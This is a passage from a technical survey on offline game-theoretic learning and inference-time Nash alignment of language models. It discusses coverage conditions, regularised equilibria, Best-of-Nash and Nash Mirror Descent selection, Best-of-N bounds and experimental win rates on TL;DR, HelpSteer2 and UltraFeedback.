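The condition would still require $\beta\ge4H^2$, which means a $\beta$ of at least 400 in a ten-step game with rewards between 0 and 1. At equilibrium, no action could then be more than about 2.5% more likely than under the reference policy. The reference policies would have a regularised gap of at most 0.24, in a game where the total reward can reach 10. The $1/n$ rate would therefore apply only where keeping the reference policies is already close to optimal, as measured by this gap.

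### Games that are not zero-sum

In the zero-sum proof, some errors cancel because the players' interests are opposed. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning* finds a different cancellation that works for any payoffs. For each player, the true gain from deviating from $\hat\pi$ is

$$
\left[V_i^\dagger-\hat V_i^\dagger\right]+\left[\hat V_i(\hat\pi)-V_i(\hat\pi)\right],
$$

where $V_i^\dagger$ is the value of a best response to the other players and hats mark estimates. The estimated gain is missing from this sum because it is zero at an equilibrium of the estimated game. There, the player's policy is also its estimated best response. To first order, both brackets therefore contain the same estimation error with opposite signs. What remains is at most $1/(2\beta)$ times the squared error against the learned opponents.

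The paper's exact method, General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium (GANE), computes such an equilibrium and has a $1/n$ rate. It assumes a solver can find the equilibrium, although doing so is believed to be intractable in general.

The cancellation requires the players to act independently. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player's action is correlated with its opponents' actions while the player follows the shared signal, but not once the player opts out. The two brackets then average errors over different combinations of actions. First-order errors remain, so the bound for coarse correlated equilibria keeps the rate $1/\sqrt n$.

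Chen and Zhang avoid the computational obstacle by assuming an α-potential game. In such a game, when one player alone changes policy, the change in that player's payoff differs by at most $\alpha$ from the change in a function $\Phi$ of the joint policy. With $\alpha=0$, any joint policy that maximises $\Phi$ is an equilibrium, and a player who improves their own payoff raises $\Phi$ by the same amount. Their exact method, Regularized Offline Potential Equilibrium (ROPE), has nearly the same bound as GANE. The bound doesn't contain $\alpha$ because the fast rate comes from the players' independence, while the potential function makes the equilibrium easier to compute.

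Every finite game is an α-potential game if $\alpha$ is large enough, but the result is informative only if $\alpha$ is small. In the coin game, the players can cycle through all four outcomes by taking turns to switch, and each switch gains 1 for the player who makes it. The potential must return to its starting value after four switches, so $\alpha$ is at least 1. No player can gain more than 1 by switching, so an allowance of $m\alpha=2$ makes the guarantee empty. The same problem affects preference games with strong cycles.

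### What the practical algorithms reach

All four practical algorithms use self-play inside the estimated game and need no new data. Each player starts from its reference policy. In every round, it moves part of the way towards the regularised best response to the other players' current policies by taking a weighted average of the log-probabilities of its current policy and that best response.

In the two zero-sum papers, the weight on the best response is $2/(t+2)$ in round $t$, counting from zero. The penalty damps possible cycling, so the last policy approaches the regularised equilibrium, and there is no need to average the policies or choose one at random as iterative χPO does. Sequential Offline Self-play Mirror Descent (SOS-MD) applies this procedure in every state of a Markov game, working backwards from the last step, and has the same side condition as ROSE.

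After $T$ rounds, the one-step version adds an error of order $1/(\beta\sqrt T)$ to the statistical bound. Matching a statistical error of $1/n$ would take on the order of $n^2$ rounds, or 100 million for 10,000 records. This is probably pessimistic, because the KL divergence of the last policies from the estimated equilibrium is at most $16/(\beta^2(T+1))$, and near an equilibrium the regularised gap grows with the square of the distance. A sharper proof might therefore need only about $n$ rounds.

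General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent (GAMD) uses a weight of $1/t$ in round $t$. This makes its update equivalent to a regularised best response to the average of the opponents' past play, so GAMD is a smoothed form of fictitious play. It outputs the mixture of the joint policies from all rounds, which is a correlated policy. Its optimisation error falls roughly as $1/T$ over $T$ rounds, so $\sqrt n$ rounds are enough to match its slower statistical rate.

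Offline Potential Mirror Descent (OPMD), the practical version of ROPE, returns the policies from a randomly chosen round. Its expected gap consists of an optimisation error of order $m^{3/2}/\sqrt T$, the allowance $m\alpha$ and the statistical term. OPMD needs about $n^2$ rounds to reach the fast rate, and running it longer does not remove the allowance.

### Coverage anchored to the reference policy

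Chen and Zhang replace the unknown equilibrium in unilateral coverage with the reference policies, and *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning* adopts the same condition. The data must cover every case in which one player does anything at all while the others follow their reference policies. For two players and a single prompt, if a share $d(a,b)$ of the data comes from the pair $(a,b)$, the condition is

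$$
d(a,b)\ge\frac{\max\{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(a),\nu_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\}}{C}\quad\text{for every pair }(a,b).
$$

A learner can check this before computing any equilibrium if the data-generating process is known. Chen and Zhang treat the data source as unknown and suggest estimating $C$ from the records. This is difficult for rare pairs, because a pair that is missing by chance looks the same as one that the source could never produce.

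The condition can require data on more action pairs than unilateral coverage does. In a game with ten actions per player and a deterministic equilibrium, unilateral coverage requires 19 of the 100 pairs. If the reference policies mix evenly over all actions, the new condition requires all 100. Its coefficient is 10 when the data are spread evenly over all pairs, compared with 100 for unilateral coverage, but it is infinite when the data contain only those 19 pairs.

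Unilateral coverage is harder to satisfy in a regularised game because the regularised equilibrium gives every action in the reference policy a positive probability, so one player's deviations can reach every pair of these actions. Neither condition holds in Cui and Du's missing-payoff game if the reference policies use all four actions and nothing is known about the missing payoff. With uniform reference policies and $\beta=0.1$, the regularised equilibrium plays $a_1$ 91% of the time and $b_1$ 95% of the time if the missing payoff is 0, but 5% and 9% of the time if it is 1. The learner can't determine from the data which equilibrium to choose, with or without a penalty.

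A reference policy that never plays $a_2$ would remove the missing pair from the regularised game. However, the learner could then never play $a_2$ either, and the regularised gap would not account for an opponent who did. If $a_2$ were the ordinary best response, $L$ would be infinite and the bound on the ordinary gap would be vacuous.

Anchoring to the reference also explains the exponential factors in the last two rows of the first table. The bounds depend on errors against the learned opponents, but the data cover the reference opponents. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a regularised policy takes an action at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as its reference does, and with $m-1$ opponents the factor becomes $e^{(m-1)/\beta}$. For two players, this is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. The bound for GANE contains the square of this factor. To keep such a factor below $n$,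 the learner can lower $\beta$ only in proportion to $1/\log n$, so the guarantee for the ordinary gap improves no faster than $1/\log n$.

For language models, the natural reference policy is the one that generated the responses. The coefficient $C$ is then easy to calculate, but it equals one divided by the probability of the rarest response the model can give. If that probability is one in a billion, $C$ is a billion, and it is far larger for long texts.

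In this case the proof can do without the condition. The loss from an estimation error depends on its average square over the responses that a regularised policy gives, and the largest error over all possible responses is needed only for convenience. Since both the player and its opponents stay within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of their references, the regularised gap is at most

$$
\frac{m\,e^{m/\beta}}{2\beta}
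$$

times the largest of the players' average squared errors on the data, however rare some responses are. With two players, the multiplier is about 7 at $\beta=1$, but almost 5 billion at $\beta=0.1$.

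## 2026: choosing a response at inference time

The alignment methods described so far change the model's parameters, which people using a commercial model over the internet can't do. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the parameters unchanged and choose among the model's responses. For each prompt, they draw $N$ responses from the reference policy and use a learned preference model to compare every pair. They then compute an equilibrium of the game in which each player picks one of these responses, and sample the final response from that equilibrium.

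The problem is still offline, because the preference model $\hat P$ comes from existing labels and may be wrong. Its error $\varepsilon$ is the root mean square difference between $\hat P$ and the true preference probability $P$, over pairs drawn independently from the reference policy. The duality gap is now in units of win probability,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=2\max_a P(a\succ\pi)-1,$$

so it runs from 0 to 1 and is half as large as in the 2024 preference game. A gap of 0.2 means that people prefer some rival response 60% of the time.

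### Three samples in a cycle

Suppose $N=3$ and the preference model gives these probabilities that people prefer the row to the column.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| $y_2$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| $y_3$ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

A rule that takes the highest average returns $y_3$, which loses to $y_2$ 60% of the time. The first method of Hosseini and colleagues, Best-of-Nash, instead solves a linear program for the probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$ of the samples:

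$$\max_{\pi,\,v}\;v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{j}\pi_j\,\hat P(y_j\succ y_i)\ge v\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $v$ is the policy's lowest win rate against any sample. The solution assigns probability 1/6 to $y_1$, 1/2 to $y_2$ and 1/3 to $y_3$, and $v$ is 0.5, so no sample beats the policy more than half the time. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, and these margins are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. If one sample beats all the others, the solution assigns it probability 1.

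The time to solve the program grows as $N^{3.5}$. The second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces it with a series of simple updates. It starts with equal probabilities. In round $t$ it computes each sample's win rate $\hat r_t(y)$ against the current mixture $\pi_t$, then updates twice:

$$
\pi'_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi'_t(y)\,e^{\hat r_t(y)/\beta},\qquad
\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi'_{t+1}(y)\,e^{\hat r_t(y)/\beta}.
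$$

The second update reuses the latest win rates as a forecast of the next round's. The output is the average of the mixtures from all $T$ rounds. In the example with $\beta=2$, the first round raises $y_3$ to 35.6% and lowers the others to 32.2% each. This improves the win rate of $y_2$, which beats $y_3$, and reduces that of $y_1$. The theory guarantees that after 270 rounds, no sample beats the average mixture more than 51% of the time.

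Both updates come from a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy, not the reference policy. The penalty therefore sets the step size without changing the target, unlike the penalties in the previous section. The proof requires $\beta\ge2$, but the main experiments use $\beta=1$. A small change to the proof relaxes the condition to $\beta\ge1$. The changes in probability between rounds add up to zero, so one can subtract 0.5 from every preference probability, which halves the largest effect those changes can have on the win rates.

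### Universal coverage

Let $C(\pi)$ again be the average ratio of a policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. Hosseini and colleagues define universal coverage as its largest value over all policies, $C=\max_\pi C(\pi)$. If the number of samples is at least $4C\log(2/\varepsilon)$, they prove that

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Best-of-Nash:}\quad&\mathrm{Gap}\le3\varepsilon C,\\
\text{Nash Mirror Descent:}\quad&\mathrm{Gap}\le5\varepsilon C,
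\end{aligned}
$$

where the second bound needs about $(2\log N+0.5)/(\varepsilon C)$ rounds.

Like the reference-anchored coefficient in the previous section, universal coverage is one divided by the probability $p_{\min}$ of the least likely response, because for every policy

$$
C(\pi)=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\le\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\sum_y\pi(y)^2\le\frac{1}{p_{\min}},
$$

and a policy that always gives the least likely response reaches this limit.

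It follows that the required $N$ is enough to collect almost every response the model can give. The chance of missing any particular response is at most $(1-1/C)^N\le e^{-N/C}\le(\varepsilon/2)^4$. This allows a shorter proof than the published one, which uses an approximate form of rejection sampling. The best rival is nearly always among the samples, so under $\hat P$ it wins at most half the time. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the true and estimated win rates of $\pi$ against $\pi'$ differ by at most

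$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)\,C(\pi')}\le\varepsilon C.$$

The gap is therefore at most $2\varepsilon C$, plus a small term for missing responses. The bound for Nash Mirror Descent has an additional term because the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds.

The table shows what the theorem requires and guarantees for a very accurate preference model with $\varepsilon=0.01$.

| Least likely response | $C$ | Samples required | Best-of-Nash bound |
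|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 212 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 2,120 | 3 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 21 million | 30,000 |

Since the gap never exceeds 1, only the first row is informative. For a one-in-a-million response, reducing the bound to 0.1 would require an error of about $3\times10^{-8}$ and 72 million samples per prompt. Real responses are far less likely. If a model writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words), each with probability one half, the full response has probability $2^{-100}$, and $C$ is at least $10^{30}$. For responses of ordinary length, the bound is uninformative at any achievable error.

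### The lower bound and its limits

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the product $\varepsilon C$ by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their example has $K$ equally likely responses, so $C=K$. According to the preference model, $y_1$ beats every other response with probability $0.5+\delta$, and all the others tie. The truth is one of two worlds, which differ from the model only in the comparison of $y_1$ with $y_2$:

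| | Model | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ | $0.5+\delta$ | $0.5+3\delta$ | $0.5-\delta$ |

The model is off by $2\delta$ in both worlds, so it gives no clue which one is true. Let $p$ be the probability with which the method answers $y_1$. In world A, the rival $y_1$ produces a gap of at least $2(1-p)\delta$. In world B, $y_2$ is the strongest response and produces a gap of at least $2p\delta$. At least one of these is $\delta$ or more. Two of the $K^2$ ordered pairs are wrong by $2\delta$, so $\varepsilon^2=8\delta^2/K^2$ and

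$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon C}{2\sqrt2}.$$

More samples don't help, because the method could know all $K$ responses and still face the same doubt about one comparison.

The construction's probabilities are valid only when $\varepsilon\le\sqrt2/(3K)$, so it never forces a gap above 1/6, which corresponds to a rival that people prefer 58% of the time. The upper bound, by contrast, exceeds 1 when $\varepsilon C$ exceeds 1/3.

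Hosseini and colleagues call the rate $\varepsilon C$ a tight characterisation of the problem, but they prove this only for equally likely responses. Other reference policies can be much easier. A response always ties with itself, so an error needs two different responses, and if their probabilities are $p$ and $p'$, the model's error on that pair is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2pp'}$. When the samples include every response, the gap of Best-of-Nash is therefore at most

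$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{p_1p_2}},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two smallest probabilities. Suppose a model has two common responses, each given about half the time, and one with a probability of one in a million. The published bound is 3 million times $\varepsilon$, while this one is 2,000 times $\varepsilon$. The lower bound leaves room for results that adapt further to the particular game, as the 2023 bounds do for Markov games.

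### Why scores are easier than comparisons

As shown earlier, when responses have true scores, a well-chosen chi-squared penalty limits the loss relative to a comparator $\pi^\dagger$ to the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^\dagger)}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the root mean square error in the estimated scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no method can guarantee a loss below a quarter of $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^\dagger)}$. They also achieve the same rate without training, by accepting a sampled response with probability proportional to how far its estimated score exceeds a threshold.

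The two rates depend differently on coverage because a score error involves one response and a preference error involves two. A rare response can magnify the average error by a factor of $\sqrt C$. Both responses in a comparison may be rare, which makes the factor $\sqrt C\times\sqrt C = C$. At a coefficient of 100, the score-based loss is of order $10\varepsilon$ and the preference gap is of order $100\varepsilon$. The score-based coefficient is also defined for a comparator of one's choice, while $C$ is determined by the rarest response.

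The usual method with scores is Best-of-N, which returns the sample with the highest estimated score. Huang, Block and colleagues show that its loss falls at first as $N$ increases, because larger samples include better responses, but then grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ in the worst case, because they also include more overrated ones. Even with the best $N$, the loss can shrink only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

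They tested this on school mathematics problems with Phi-3-Mini, a model with about 3.8 billion parameters, and 8,192 samples. With the weakest score model, Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while their method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest score model, both methods gained 12 to 13%. The comparison somewhat favours their method because they tuned its penalty but fixed $N$ for Best-of-N.

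### Tests on three datasets

Hosseini and colleagues tested their methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets: TL;DR (summaries), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback (following instructions). They drew 64 responses per prompt from LLaMA3-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, and used a preference model of the same size to compare them. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged each chosen response against an answer from the dataset. It judged each pair in both orders, and a split verdict counted as half a win.

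| Dataset | One random sample | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

All three selection rules do much better than a randomly sampled response. The differences among the rules are small for a test of only 100 prompts, and the tables include no margins of error.

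On TL;DR, the win rate rose steadily with the number of samples and reached that of a DPO-fine-tuned version of the model. Hosseini and colleagues left the other datasets out of this comparison because the DPO model had trained on them. Changing $\beta$ had almost no effect on Nash Mirror Descent, as expected for a step size. Replacing the preference model with PairRM, which is 20 times smaller, also made little difference. The choice of base model did matter, with Mistral-Instruct doing best and the much smaller Gemma-SFT worst.

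One experiment compared preferences with scores by training a preference model and a score model from the same 4-billion-parameter base on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. With 128 samples per prompt, Best-of-N with the score model won 64% of comparisons and Best-of-Nash won 68%, compared with 47% for a random sample.

A further test used Nash-MD, which fine-tunes a model towards an equilibrium. On HelpSteer2, fine-tuning a 0.6-billion-parameter base model raised its win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%, compared with 50.5% for Best-of-Nash and 52.0% for Nash Mirror Descent. Fine-tuning mostly turned losses into draws, and outright wins rose only from 13% to 14%. The fine-tuning run made a single pass over the data at one setting, so a better-tuned run might close some of the gap. Fine-tuning also needs no extra computation per answer, while choosing among 64 samples takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

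### How selection succeeds where the bound is vacuous

When $N=64$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem's sample requirement allows at most five possible responses. Yet the methods work on models that can write a practically unlimited number of responses.

One reason is that the experiments measure an easier quantity. The duality gap depends on the strongest rival, whereas the judge compared each response with one fixed answer. The two goals can conflict. In the three-sample cycle, always answering $y_3$ wins 80% of the time against $y_1$, while the equilibrium wins 50%.

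Rare responses matter much less against a fixed opponent. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the fact that Best-of-N never makes a response more than $N$ times as likely as the reference policy does. The same is true of Best-of-Nash, averaged over the random samples, so its coverage coefficient is at most $N$. If the opponent is the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz step above then limits the difference between true and estimated win rates to $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, or $8\varepsilon$ for 64 samples, however rare some responses are.

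Sriraman and Block prove that Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ has the best possible worst-case win rate against the reference policy, up to a logarithmic factor. They assume that true scores exist, which rules out cyclic preferences, and measure the score model's error by how often it misorders two typical responses. Their result is more favorable to Best-of-N than that of Huang, Block and colleagues because the earlier result concerns average scores, which a few rare responses with extreme scores can dominate. Best-of-N still picks overrated responses if $N$ is too large. Sriraman and Block avoid this by choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the samples, so drawing more samples does no harm.

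Their theory doesn't fully explain the experiments either. Ignoring constants, their bound for Best-of-N exceeds 1 at $N=64$ even if the score model misorders only 1% of pairs. Their extension to other opponents also requires the reference policy to be reasonably likely to generate the opponent's answers, but it is not reasonably likely to generate particular texts from a dataset. All these bounds allow the model's errors on any two texts to be unrelated. In practice, a preference model probably treats similar texts similarly, so what it learned from typical responses carries over to many that weren't in its training data.

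Cycles also seem to matter little in these data. Hosseini and colleagues found that in 73.8% of sets of 64 samples, the response with the highest average win rate beat every other sample. In those sets, the equilibrium is that response alone, so choosing by average win rate gives the same answer as Best-of-Nash. If this share held on all three datasets, Best-of-Nash's entire advantage over that method would come from the remaining 26.2% of sets, where it would be between 3 and 12 percentage points.

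Other work also finds few cycles. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which uses language models to compare solutions to hard problems, preferences were consistent in 89 to 98% of triples, compared with 75% for coin flips. Some cycles are also harmless. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) divides responses into acceptable and unacceptable, and proves that the one with the most wins is acceptable if every comparison between the two groups is correct. With $B$ unacceptable responses, each acceptable one wins at least $B$ times and each unacceptable one wins at most $B-1$ times, regardless of cycles within either group. In the tournament experiments, however, the correct solution beat an incorrect one only 78 to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset and the model.

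Drawing only 64 samples also keeps most rare responses out of the game. A response with a probability of one in a million appears in at most 0.0064% of such sets, so the preference model can rarely overrate it. An excellent response that the language model almost never writes is just as unlikely to appear, and Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that finding it would still require fine-tuning.
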